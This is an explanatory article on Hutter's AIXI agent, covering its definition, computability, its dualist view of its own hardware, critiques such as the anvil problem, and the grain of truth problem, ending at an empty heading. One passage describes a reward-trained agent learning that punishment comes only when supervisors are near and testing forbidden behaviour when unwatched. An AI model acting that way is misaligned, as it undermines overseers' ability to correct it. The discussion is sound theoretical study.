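# AIXI's separation from its environment and the grain of truth problem

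## What is AIXI, and why is it missing from its own hypotheses?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It combines Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s for predicting any sequence that a computer program could produce with the rule from decision theory that an agent should take the action with the highest expected payoff. No program can carry out the definition exactly, however fast the computer, but it serves as a standard for learning and acting well in a world about which the agent initially knows only that some program could describe it.

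AIXI's hypotheses cover every world that a computer could simulate, but they leave out AIXI itself in two ways. First, AIXI models the world as a machine outside itself, so none of its hypotheses describes the agent as part of the world. Second, a world that contains another AIXI is in general too hard to compute to be among the hypotheses. These two defects have different causes, and repairing one can leave the other in place.

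### The definition

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, uses a robot as the example. The robot's actions move its motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

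A policy and an environment determine what happens in this loop. The policy gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It tries to get as much reward as possible, discounting later rewards so that the total stays finite.

AIXI's hypotheses are environments, and Hutter includes every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. A number is lower semicomputable if some program can print estimates that never decrease and that converge to the number, even if the program can't show how close each estimate is. An example is the probability that a computer prints a certain string when coin flips supply its program. One can run all programs side by side and add a program's share to the total each time one finishes printing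 the string. The total never decreases, but nobody can tell at any moment how much is still to be added. Computability is stricter, since it requires a program that can calculate the number to any desired accuracy in finite time. Limit computability is looser than lower semicomputability because the estimates must converge but may rise and fall along the way.

AIXI uses the class of lower semicomputable environments because a program can list all of them, as Hutter showed in the original paper, whereas no program can list exactly the computable ones. The drawback is that some of the listed environments are "semimeasures", whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) informally interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends at that point.

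Each hypothesis ν (the Greek letter nu) then gets a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A 10-bit environment has weight 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million, so AIXI starts out strongly in favour of simple worlds without ruling out any complicated one. The average of all hypotheses under these weights is the mixture ξ (xi):

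ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The term on the right of the sum is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁ to eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. The double bar separates the percepts, to which the environment assigns probabilities, from the actions, which it receives as input. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* skips the probabilities and sums over environment programs directly, giving each program the weight 2^(−length).

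AIXI learns by Bayes' rule. After each percept, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights.

Suppose a box has two buttons, marked 0 and 1, and the only percept is a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose also that there are only two hypotheses. Under "coin", the reward is 1 with probability ½ whichever button the agent presses. Under "copy", the reward is the number on the button. Say coin takes 2 bits to describe and copy takes 5, so their initial weights are 1/4 and 1/32. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference of 3 bits affects the result.) The agent repeatedly presses 1 and receives 1. Each of these percepts has probability ½ under coin and probability 1 under copy, so coin's weight halves each time and copy's stays the same.

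| Presses of 1 that paid 1 | Coin, before rescaling | Copy, before rescaling | Copy's share | Expected reward for pressing 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 11% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1/4,096 | 1/32 | 99.2% | 0.996 |

Three presses make up for copy's three-bit handicap. If pressing 1 even once gave a reward of 0, copy's weight would drop to zero permanently. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs that no longer fit the history.

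The last column shows the agent's choice when only the next reward counts: pressing 1 is better from the start. In general an action also changes what the agent can do later and what it will find out, so AIXI has to plan. With m for the last step it cares about, it takes the action

arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The ξ term is the mixture's probability for the whole run of percepts up to step m, with the past fixed at what actually happened. The bracket is the reward still to come, and each γ (gamma) is the discount on its step. Σ_eₘ sums over all possible last percepts, which gives an average, and max_aₘ picks the last action that makes this average highest. The same two operations, averaging over percepts and then maximizing over actions, repeat back to the present. "Arg max" gives the best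 action rather than its value. For an agent with an endless future, m goes to infinity. The formula contains no separate instruction to learn, because fixing the past inside ξ already reweights the hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

An agent that plans like this is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it maximizes expected discounted reward under its own mixture, whatever that mixture is. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses are all lower semicomputable environments, with weights 2^(−K).

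### Why the mixture learns

The mixture is a sum of terms none of which is negative, so it can never be smaller than any one of them. For every hypothesis ν in the class and every history,

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Mathematicians call this dominance. Nearly every favorable result that can be proved about AIXI's learning depends on it, even though it looks trivial.

Suppose the true environment is deterministic and has a complexity of 100 bits, and at each step the mixture predicts the percept to which it gives the highest probability. If the prediction is wrong, the percept that actually came had a probability of at most ½, since another percept had at least as much. So every error at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the actual history. That probability starts at no more than 1 and, by dominance, never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the mixture makes at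 most 100 errors, however long it runs.

When the environment involves chance, even a predictor that knows the truth makes errors, but Solomonoff's method does nearly as well. If the informed predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E, a result of Hutter's that Leike and Hutter cite. The corresponding theorem for agents is that AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges to the truth. This theorem covers only the policy AIXI follows, and Leike stresses that AIXI may stay wrong for ever about actions it never tries.

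All of this requires the true environment to be in the class. A hypothesis that starts with weight zero keeps weight zero, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the existing weight. Game theorists call dominance a "grain of truth". The agent's initial beliefs can give the true environment a tiny weight, but it must be above zero. Leike and Hutter consider this a rather weak assumption, given how large the class is. Leike adds that our universe is probably in the class, since current physical theories are computable. That seems fair for a world of rocks, weather and ordinary computers.

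### Actions as free inputs

The first defect is visible in the double bar. An environment program receives the agent's actions from outside, as a game console receives button presses, and returns percepts. It specifies what the agent would see after any possible sequence of actions, but it assigns no probability to the actions themselves. So no hypothesis in the class, however long its program, covers why the agent chooses one action over another, or the fact that the choice is made by hardware in the same physical world the agent acts on.

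AIXI is a dualist model, in which the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels for actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. They write that AIXI assumes its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who has no reason to suspect that the game is simulating them. Leike points out that this picture is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. It is false for a robot, because the world contains the robot and the world's physics carries out its computations. Such an agent is called an embedded agent, and AIXI has no way of suspecting that it is one. This leads to the well-known worry that AIXI would see no harm in dropping an anvil on its own computer.

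AIXI's dualism comes from the form of its hypotheses, not from its power. The button-presser with its two hypotheses could run on a pocket calculator, yet it is just as dualist as AIXI, because neither "coin" nor "copy" explains what produces the presses. Adding more hypotheses of the same form would not help.

Changing the form of the hypotheses would not fix the second defect. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct repair, an agent they call joint AIXI, whose mixture assigns probabilities to actions and percepts together, as a single sequence. Its hypotheses cover the agent's actions, but the agent is still harder to compute than any hypothesis in the mixture, so the actions come from a source outside the class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore analyze the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Conversely, Leike's thesis closes the computability gap with reflective oracles, which answer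 questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, but it keeps the dualist loop throughout.

### Harder to compute than its own hypotheses

The explanation for the second defect starts with a classic diagonal argument. We first set actions aside and consider the mixture of all lower semicomputable predictors of a string of bits. We then build a sequence by choosing, at each position, the bit to which the mixture gives the lower probability.

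The less likely of two bits has a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture gives the first bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, the first ten bits at most 1/1,024, and the first n bits at most 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose some hypothesis in the class generates exactly this sequence and has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By dominance, the mixture must then give every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But it gives the first 101 bits at most 2⁻¹⁰¹, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a hypothesis of any weight 2⁻ᵏ at n = k + 1, so no hypothesis in the class generates the sequence.

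The diagonal argument excludes worlds that contradict the mixture at every step. A second AIXI is not such a world, because it picks actions for their expected reward, and the first AIXI's mixture may well predict those actions. So the argument alone doesn't show that AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses, although people sometimes talk as if it did. Showing that requires knowing how hard AIXI is to compute, which Leike and Hutter worked out.

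Their first result is that no program computes AIXI, and the proof applies the same trick to the agent. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then another program could run an environment that gives the agent reward 0 as long as it does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step after it first deviates. This environment would be in the class, say with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In it, AIXI follows its own policy and gets reward 0 forever. Since AIXI learns the value of its own policy, its estimate of its future reward falls towards 0 and eventually drops below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But the hypothesis that describes this environment has predicted everything correctly, so its weight is still at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and under that hypothesis deviating would give reward 1 at every later step. Deviating is therefore worth at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is more than the plan AIXI considers best. This contradicts AIXI being Bayes-optimal,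 so the program cannot exist.

AIXI is also missing from the environments that are only lower semicomputable. Suppose a world contains a second AIXI with a fixed way of breaking ties. The second AIXI receives the first one's actions as percepts, and the first receives the second's actions, with certainty, as its own percepts. If this world were lower semicomputable, a program could compute estimates of each action's probability that only rise toward the true value, and wait until one passed ½. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so that must be the action the second AIXI takes. The program could thus compute the second AIXI's choices, which Leike and Hutter's theorem rules out.

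The mixture ξ is lower semicomputable and belongs to the class, but AIXI falls outside it because of how it uses ξ. To choose an action, AIXI has to divide one number by another with only rising estimates of both, then compare the results for different actions, and rising estimates do not settle such comparisons.

Leike and Hutter measure how far AIXI falls outside its own hypotheses with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how difficult they are to compute, including those no ordinary program can solve. Δ⁰₁ means computable, Σ⁰₁ corresponds to lower semicomputable, and Δ⁰₂ to limit computable. Each further Δ level adds another layer of "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. A problem is "hard" for a level if it is at least as difficult as every problem on that level. A Σ⁰₁-hard policy would solve the halting problem,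 and a Π⁰₂-hard one is beyond even limit computation.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original value, endless future | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |
| AIXI, original value, finite lifetime | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| AIXI, recursive value, either horizon | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Agent that knows its (computable) environment | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |

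Two things raise AIXI's level in the arithmetical hierarchy. The first is that it must detect ties between actions. If the estimated values of two actions are 0.7312 and 0.7311 after a year of computing, the true values may be equal or may differ in the ninth decimal place, and no finite amount of computation can determine which. The choice hardly matters in such a case, so an agent that accepts a loss of up to ε can skip the question, which lowers its level by one.

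The other is a quirk of Hutter's original planning formula, given above. It multiplies rewards by the probability of the whole future, so rewards count only in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the world goes on forever with no further reward. The second action has the higher value under the original formula. Under their "recursive" value, which counts each reward as it arrives, the first does. For an endless future, using the recursive value also lowers the upper bound by a level.

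Hutter had earlier described AIXI as "only limit-computable". This is correct for an agent that uses the recursive value and accepts a loss of ε, which is the positive result Leike and Hutter sought. They state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, which the table supports for the original value with an endless future. Exactly optimal AIXI with the recursive value is no higher than Δ⁰₃ and at least as hard as the halting problem, which leaves a gap between the bounds. The hardness entries for AIXI also depend on a suitable choice of the programming language used to measure K, but the theorem that no program computes AIXI holds for every choice.

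Accepting a small loss doesn't always bring AIXI back among its hypotheses, because for some choices of the language, any policy that always stays within 1/9 of the optimum would solve the halting problem. Adding AIXI to the class doesn't help either, because this changes the mixture, and the agent that is optimal for the new mixture will typically be even harder to compute. Leike writes that "a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment."

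One AIXI can still predict another in some cases. Suppose the second AIXI faces two levers, where the left always gives a reward of 1 and the right always gives 0. It may well try both and then keep pulling the left one. A program that pulls the left lever from step 3 on is very short, so the first AIXI gives that hypothesis substantial weight and will soon predict the second perfectly. If the lifetime is fixed, some hypothesis always fits, because a finite table can list everything the second AIXI would do. But the table may have more bits than the lifetime has steps, and then a bound of one error per bit allows an error at every step. In a game with no end, where the second AIXI's behaviour never settles into a pattern that a program could produce, there may be no fitting hypothesis. The first AIXI might still predict well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

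## What goes wrong when AIXI is placed inside the world it models?

AIXI's dualism is harmless when the agent really is outside its world, as a chess program is, but it becomes a false belief once AIXI runs on a machine that the world can damage. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger (2014) develops an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that this belief would make AIXI a danger to itself, however much computing power it had. The underlying problem, which they call naturalized induction, is how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself.

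### The anvil argument

Suppose that someone has built AIXI on an impossibly powerful chip and put the chip in a robot, with a camera for eyes and motors for arms. AIXI does well in the laboratory, so its owners let it design its own experiments. One of the experiments it chooses is to let an anvil fall on its own head. The reasoning behind this prediction has four steps:

1. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and returns percepts.
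2. So no hypothesis says that AIXI's future choices depend on a physical object that can change or break.
3. So AIXI never expects damage to the chip to stop it from choosing, or to make it choose badly.
4. So AIXI has no particular reason to protect the chip, and may destroy it out of curiosity or for spare parts.

Step 1 is the definition, and step 2 follows from it. A commenter objected that AIXI's programs can simulate anything computable, including a scientist who knows that AIXI is a chip. Bensinger granted this, but such a program describes the chip as another object in the world, never as the source of the actions the program receives.

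The inference from step 3 to step 4 is shaky. Some programs in AIXI's class ignore all input once an anvil has landed and output a reward of 0 from then on. In these programs, AIXI can still choose actions after the anvil lands, but they have no effect, which is reason enough for an agent that maximizes reward to leave the anvil alone. Whether AIXI does so depends on how much weight it gives these programs before the anvil falls.

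According to Bensinger, AIXI would give very little weight to the possibility that its experience will end. AIXI favours shorter programs, and a program that fits everything it has seen and then halts needs an extra instruction to halt, so it is longer than one that fits the same history and continues. AIXI has also never experienced a halt that could count as evidence for the longer program.

This comparison looks less secure once AIXI has learned some physics. Its best hypothesis might then be a simulation of the laboratory, plus a rule for reading percepts off the camera cable. If the camera is smashed in the simulation, the cable stops carrying a signal. The program predicts this without extra code, but would need extra code to predict anything else. Another commenter made roughly this point about program length, and it seems right for the camera.

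AIXI can learn to protect its camera and motors in the ordinary way, but it has no comparable reason to protect the chip it runs on, so a narrower form of the anvil argument survives. The same hypothesis needs a rule for AIXI's actions, and the simple one is that they set the voltages on the cables to the motors. Under that rule, the simulated chip plays no part in setting the voltages. If the anvil hits the chip but misses the camera and the motors, the hypothesis predicts that the picture will stay sharp and the arms will keep obeying. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, wrote in the discussion under his post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* that the agent might notice that its memory chips mirror its reasoning, but it wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting them.

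None of this depends on AIXI being too hard to compute, although Bensinger sometimes raises that problem as well. He wants to replace AIXI's programs with two-part hypotheses, each consisting of a physical world and a "bridge" that specifies which events in that world are the agent's experiences. AIXI starts with one bridge and can't revise it. He concedes that his alternative is still informal.

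Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant generalized the point in *Embedded Agency* (2019), where dropping anvils is just one of the things that can go wrong for an agent inside its world. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives inside her world. AIXI is their model of Alexei. Emmy has no fixed channels for actions and percepts, and her world is too big for her to model in full. She can alter herself, and she is made of ordinary parts that may fail or work against her.

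### Death as the end of percepts

In his 2014 posts, Bensinger also claimed that AIXI can't even consider its own death. This is wrong about standard AIXI. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, and *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets the probability missing at a step as the chance that the agent dies at that step. Death here means that no percept arrives. The policy needs the latest percept to pick the next action, so the interaction ends.

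The paper proves that, for an agent that maximizes reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. If rewards range from 0 to 1, nothing is worse than that, so an agent that knows its environment will try to stay alive. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here subtracting 1 makes the agent try to die, because a life that gave 0.7 per step now gives −0.3, while death still counts as 0.

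The mathematics also allows another reading. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the missing probability can just as naturally represent total ignorance about what comes next. They compute expected utility with a method designed for imprecise probabilities and get AIXI's usual recursive value as a special case.

Even if AIXI can represent death, it may not expect it at the right moment. Each percept it receives is evidence for the hypotheses that predicted survival. Suppose AIXI initially assigns equal probability to a safe world and one that kills it with probability 10% at each step. After it survives 20 steps, its probability for the dangerous world falls to 11%, because the chance of surviving that long there is only 12%. However dangerous the world really is, in every history AIXI survives, the probability of death it expects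 on its actual path tends to zero. The estimate can stay high for actions it has never tried, so AIXI may expect the anvil to kill it, but this is not guaranteed.

Bensinger's remaining complaint is that a program that halts describes the end of everything, not a world that goes on without AIXI. The distinction doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about its own reward, but it would matter to anyone who wanted the agent to care about what happens after it is gone.

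### Learning about the chip in time

Bensinger published comments from three unnamed AIXI researchers on drafts of his posts. One replied that any learner can make the anvil mistake, because an agent that has never seen what a falling anvil does may drop one on itself even if it knows its own algorithm. A reader added that his children had needed constant supervision to survive.

Bensinger replied by distinguishing mistakes caused by too little data from mistakes caused by a bad prior. A newborn lacks data, but an adult who has never been hit by an anvil has seen what happens to other people and expects the same for himself. Because of its prior, AIXI could watch a thousand identical robots get hit by anvils and learn exactly what happens to them, without concluding anything about its own ability to choose.

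Readers have proposed cases in which AIXI would learn to protect its hardware. Suppose one AIXI runs on several machines in different cities that share their data. Each time a machine breaks, AIXI loses its view of that city and its ability to act there, and it can learn to prevent such losses as it would learn anything else. This seems correct, but it works because the agent survives losing one machine and can learn from the loss. An AIXI that runs on a single chip cannot learn this way, because it does not survive the first loss.

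Most of Bensinger's post is a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI, who suggests that its owners could train it to avoid danger by lowering its reward whenever it lifts an anvil. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly, which may differ from what is actually deadly. A few small punishments near a cliff also wouldn't rule out a large reward at the bottom. And AIXI would learn that the punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, so when unsupervised it would have good reason to test whether approaching the cliff is still punished. These are fair objections, though the last one applies to any agent trained by reward, dualist or not.

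Bensinger also argues that a better design must exist, because people don't drop anvils on their own heads, but this is weak evidence. Many people who believed in an immaterial soul still kept away from cliffs, helped by pain and watchful parents, and people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. According to a comment by his co-author Cole Wyeth, Hutter thinks the agent will watch its hand through its camera and so form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. However, that part is the chip, which is the only component AIXI had no reason to protect.

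The anonymous specialist also had an answer for the chip. If choosing action 1 has the effect of action 2 from step 718 on, that is another environment with the swap written into its program, and AIXI can learn it.

Wyeth has worked this idea out and argues that it requires a change to AIXI. The difficulty arises when AIXI's history contains an action it would not have chosen. Suppose engineers hold a magnet to the chip, and the robot raises its left arm when AIXI's formula outputs "right". The natural way to extend the formula to such histories is to take "left" as given and plan onward as though AIXI will control all its later actions. AIXI then learns what happens when the left arm goes up, but learns nothing about how magnets affect its actions.

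Wyeth's modified agent ignores the recorded actions. At each step it recalculates its past choices from its percepts and treats those as its actions. If it calculates that it chose "right" but sees the left arm move, it has evidence that the world sometimes changes its actions. Wyeth proves that, under any such tampering, this agent receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an untampered AIXI would in a world that includes the tampering. It therefore handles interference as well as AIXI handles any other feature of an environment.

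This gives the engineers a way to teach the agent about its chip. They interfere with the chip harmlessly, with a magnet or a little heat, and the shortest explanation of when the arms fail to carry out the agent's choices will involve the chip's physics. That physics also predicts that if an anvil crushed the chip, the arms would never carry out the agent's choices again and the reward might stay at 0 forever, so the agent leaves the anvil alone. The agent keeps the chip safe because it believes that damage would garble its choices, though it still doesn't believe that the chip makes them.

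The theorem covers only the equivalence. The step from magnets to anvils is an informal argument that relies on engineers doing the tampering before the agent does something fatal. It also assumes the agent can recalculate its past choices perfectly. A real approximation that received a faster processor would recalculate some of its earlier choices differently, and might attribute the difference to tampering.

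### When others can read the agent's code

Soares makes a different complaint in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, using AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most time t per step. Hutter showed that it does at least as well as any program within those limits whose performance can be formally proved. Soares built a small game in which an AIXItl that is part of the world loses to a trivial program.

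A robot called Rob holds goods worth $1, and another robot, Omega, holds goods worth $100. Omega will trade only if it can see that Rob has committed itself. Omega is too weak to simulate Rob, so it reads the first eight memory registers of Rob's computer and checks that they contain a short program that will drop the $1 and then do nothing else for a turn. Rob can pass this check and get the $100 by running a few lines of fixed code. If Rob runs AIXItl instead, it can never pass, however long it trains, because AIXItl controls only what goes into its output register, and its own program occupies the registers that would have to be rewritten.

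Soares offers a second game for readers who find this contrived. If Rob and Omega cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but finding out how takes heavy computation, which gives off heat. Omega defects whenever Rob warms up, and then both get 1. A sensible Rob would stop computing and cooperate to get 2, but AIXItl has no way to stop running through a vast number of programs at every step.

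Wyeth replies that such situations almost never occur, and that people would do little better in them. For example, a patient whose doctor will treat him only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern can't directly control his neurons, and at best can direct his attention. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI the same ability by adding actions that select which computations to run next. He also points out that AIXI itself has no code to read, since no program computes it.

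Soares's examples do show that AIXItl loses its optimality once its own workings affect the outcome. Wyeth's repaired version may well win both games, but it would be a different agent, so Hutter's guarantees for AIXItl wouldn't automatically apply to it. Soares and Wyeth disagree less than it seems, since Soares calls AIXI a powerful model that is no use for studying agents that rewrite themselves, and Wyeth agrees that AIXI is not a model of self-improvement.

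### When the agent decides that its choices have no effect

Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, worries about the opposite of the anvil problem. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the agent understands its physical situation too well. Put an approximation of AIXI in an indestructible box, with one wire for percepts and one for actions. Two hypotheses fit everything it sees:

- Model 1 simulates the physical world, but sets the signal on the action wire to whatever the agent chooses.
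- Model 2 simulates the physical world and ignores the agent's choices. The simulation includes the computer in the box, so the right signals appear on the wire anyway.

Model 1 has to specify where in the universe the agent's choices enter, which Christiano puts at 10,000 bits. Model 2 therefore starts with 2^10,000 times the weight of Model 1. But under Model 2 every action has the same value, so it can't guide the agent, and neither can Model 1, which has almost no weight. Odd hypotheses in between the two guide the agent instead. Under one of them, the agent's choices might have no effect unless it outputs a particular string of 19 bits, which brings a huge reward. The agent tries the string, nothing happens, and it moves on to the next string.

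Wyeth's first answer is that AIXI receives its actions as free input. As long as its arms do what it chose, copying the choice is a shorter explanation than deriving it from the physics of the chip. But free input doesn't remove the need for Christiano's 10,000 bits, which specify where the actions enter the physical world rather than explain why AIXI chose them.

A better reason to doubt Model 2 comes partly from Christiano himself, whose argument begins by pretending that a physical computer can do perfect Solomonoff induction. No program reproduces the real AIXI's choices in general, so Model 2 may not exist for it. An approximation does have a Model 2, but it can't simulate itself quickly enough to check more than a few of that model's predictions. If it treats each unchecked bit on the action wire as a coin flip, 10,000 such bits are enough to cancel Model 2's initial advantage. Christiano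 doubts that this would save the agent, because a sensible reasoner would give decent odds to Model 2 getting all the bits right, and an agent that can watch its own circuits would have even more reason to.

Wyeth's second answer is that hypotheses on which nothing matters add the same amount to every action, so they cancel out and only the remaining hypotheses affect the choice. Christiano agrees that they cancel, but he worries about the remaining ones. A reader suggested that the odd hypotheses cancel as well, since for each one that predicts a reward for some string, an equally short one predicts a loss. That may be roughly true, but because rewards are bounded, the pairs don't balance exactly. An agent that already averages 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 but lose up to 0.9. The question is still open for approximations of AIXI.

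Wyeth originally presented his collected answers as rebuttals of nearly all criticisms of AIXI. He later withdrew this claim as a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but too informal to show exactly what fails and why.

### Predicting actions and percepts as one sequence

Wyeth and Hutter tried to make one of these failures exact by studying joint AIXI, the agent with a single mixture over actions and percepts. It gets the probability of the next percept by division:

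ξ(eₜ | history, aₜ) = ξ(history, aₜ, eₜ) / ξ(history, aₜ)

In AIXI, a hypothesis loses weight only for predicting percepts badly, while in joint AIXI it also loses weight for predicting actions badly. The agent's own choices therefore count as evidence about the world in joint AIXI.

In the earlier example of the box with two buttons, the agent keeps pressing 1 and receiving 1. One hypothesis is that the presses are coin flips and the reward copies the button. Another is that the agent always presses 1 and the rewards are coin flips. In each round, the first gives the observed press a probability of ½ and the second gives the observed reward a probability of ½, so after 20 rounds their relative weights are unchanged. AIXI, which doesn't judge hypotheses by how well they predict the presses, would by then favour copying by a factor of about a million. Joint AIXI can still do well here, because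 a third hypothesis, "always press 1, and the reward copies the button", predicts the presses and rewards together better than either of the others. But this requires a program that predicts the presses, and there may not be one.

Wyeth and Hutter's negative result uses this simple environment, in which each percept returns the agent's last action. They adapt a theorem on sequence prediction by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never settles on the pattern. The probability it gives to the correct percept drops below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely often. If that level were 0.9, a hundred such lapses would push the probability of the whole run below 1 in 37,000, and further lapses would drive it to 0. AIXI's own mixture can't fail in this way, because dominance keeps the probability of the run from ever falling below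 the copying environment's initial weight. The joint mixture lacks that guarantee even for an environment this simple.

Normalizing the joint mixture restores much of what was lost. The mixture is a semimeasure, so one can rescale it at each step until the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after this normalization the probability of the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions, as long as percepts keep coming. Since rescaling fixes the problem, the original mixture can't have been favouring the wrong percept. It was assigning the missing probability to no percept arriving at all, which *Death and Suicide* interprets as the agent continuing to expect its own death.

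The positive theorem doesn't establish how fast the learning goes. It is an open question whether the result extends to environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think this unlikely.

Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. The negative result relies on a sequence of actions that an adversary picks and no program could generate. Joint AIXI picks actions for their expected reward, so it may never produce such a sequence. The positive result covers only percepts that follow actions the agent takes, and an agent can predict all of those correctly while remaining wrong about everything it hasn't tried. The repair is also incomplete. Although joint AIXI's hypotheses can include the possibility that its actions will turn to noise after an anvil falls, it still plans as if it will pick the best action at every later step.

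In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring remove the boundary between agent and environment. The environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) instead uses hypotheses about the physical universe and about which computations are running in it, including the agent's own.

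## How can an agent's hypotheses include agents like itself?

An agent that is separate from its environment, as AIXI is, can still share that environment with other agents. To predict them, it needs hypotheses about how they choose their actions, and AIXI in general has none for agents as capable as itself. Game theorists faced the same problem before AIXI existed. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on beliefs that contain a grain of truth, meaning that they assign positive probability to the other players' actual strategies. Their theorem assumes such beliefs but doesn't show how to construct them. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for beliefs over that same class.

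The word "large" excludes trivial solutions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, mention two classes that don't help. One contains a single policy for each player, chosen so that together they form a Nash equilibrium. Each policy is then optimal against the others, but the players have nothing to learn. The other contains all policies, including every best response, but it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many policies.

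### A small class that works

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At each step, both players choose to cooperate or defect, and each gets a reward:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/4 |

For every step t, let the class contain the policy "cooperate until step t or until the other defects, then defect forever". Let it also contain the policy that never defects first.

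Suppose an agent believes that the other player follows some policy in this class. Once either of them has defected, the agent expects the other player to defect forever, so it should defect too, since 1/4 is better than 0. Until then, the history is always unbroken cooperation, so the agent only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. If it is sure that the other player will defect from step 10 on, it should defect at step 9, which earns 1 instead of 3/4 without lowering its later rewards. If it is unsure, it weighs the possible steps, but it still chooses either a step at which to defect first or never to do so. The class has a policy for each of these choices, so it always contains a best response, whatever the agent's prior is.

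This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates at step 1 and then copies the other player's last action. Suppose the agent thinks the other player is 90% likely to always defect and 10% likely to play tit-for-tat, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Cooperating at step 1 lowers the agent's reward at that step by 1/4. It helps only against tit-for-tat, where it raises the reward at step 2 by 3/4, so the expected gain is 10% of 0.9 × 3/4, or about 0.07. This is less than 1/4, so the agent should defect.

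If the other agent cooperates at step 1, it must be tit-for-tat, and it will defect at step 2. The agent should still cooperate at step 2, because it loses 1/4 but regains a cooperating partner at step 3, which is worth 0.9 × 3/4, or about 0.68. The best policy therefore defects once and then, if the other agent cooperated, cooperates from step 2 on. No policy in the class does this, because tit-for-tat cooperates at step 1 and the rest never cooperate again once they have started defecting. Adding the missing policy enlarges the class that beliefs range over, and in general new best responses then lie outside the larger class.

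### Reflective oracles

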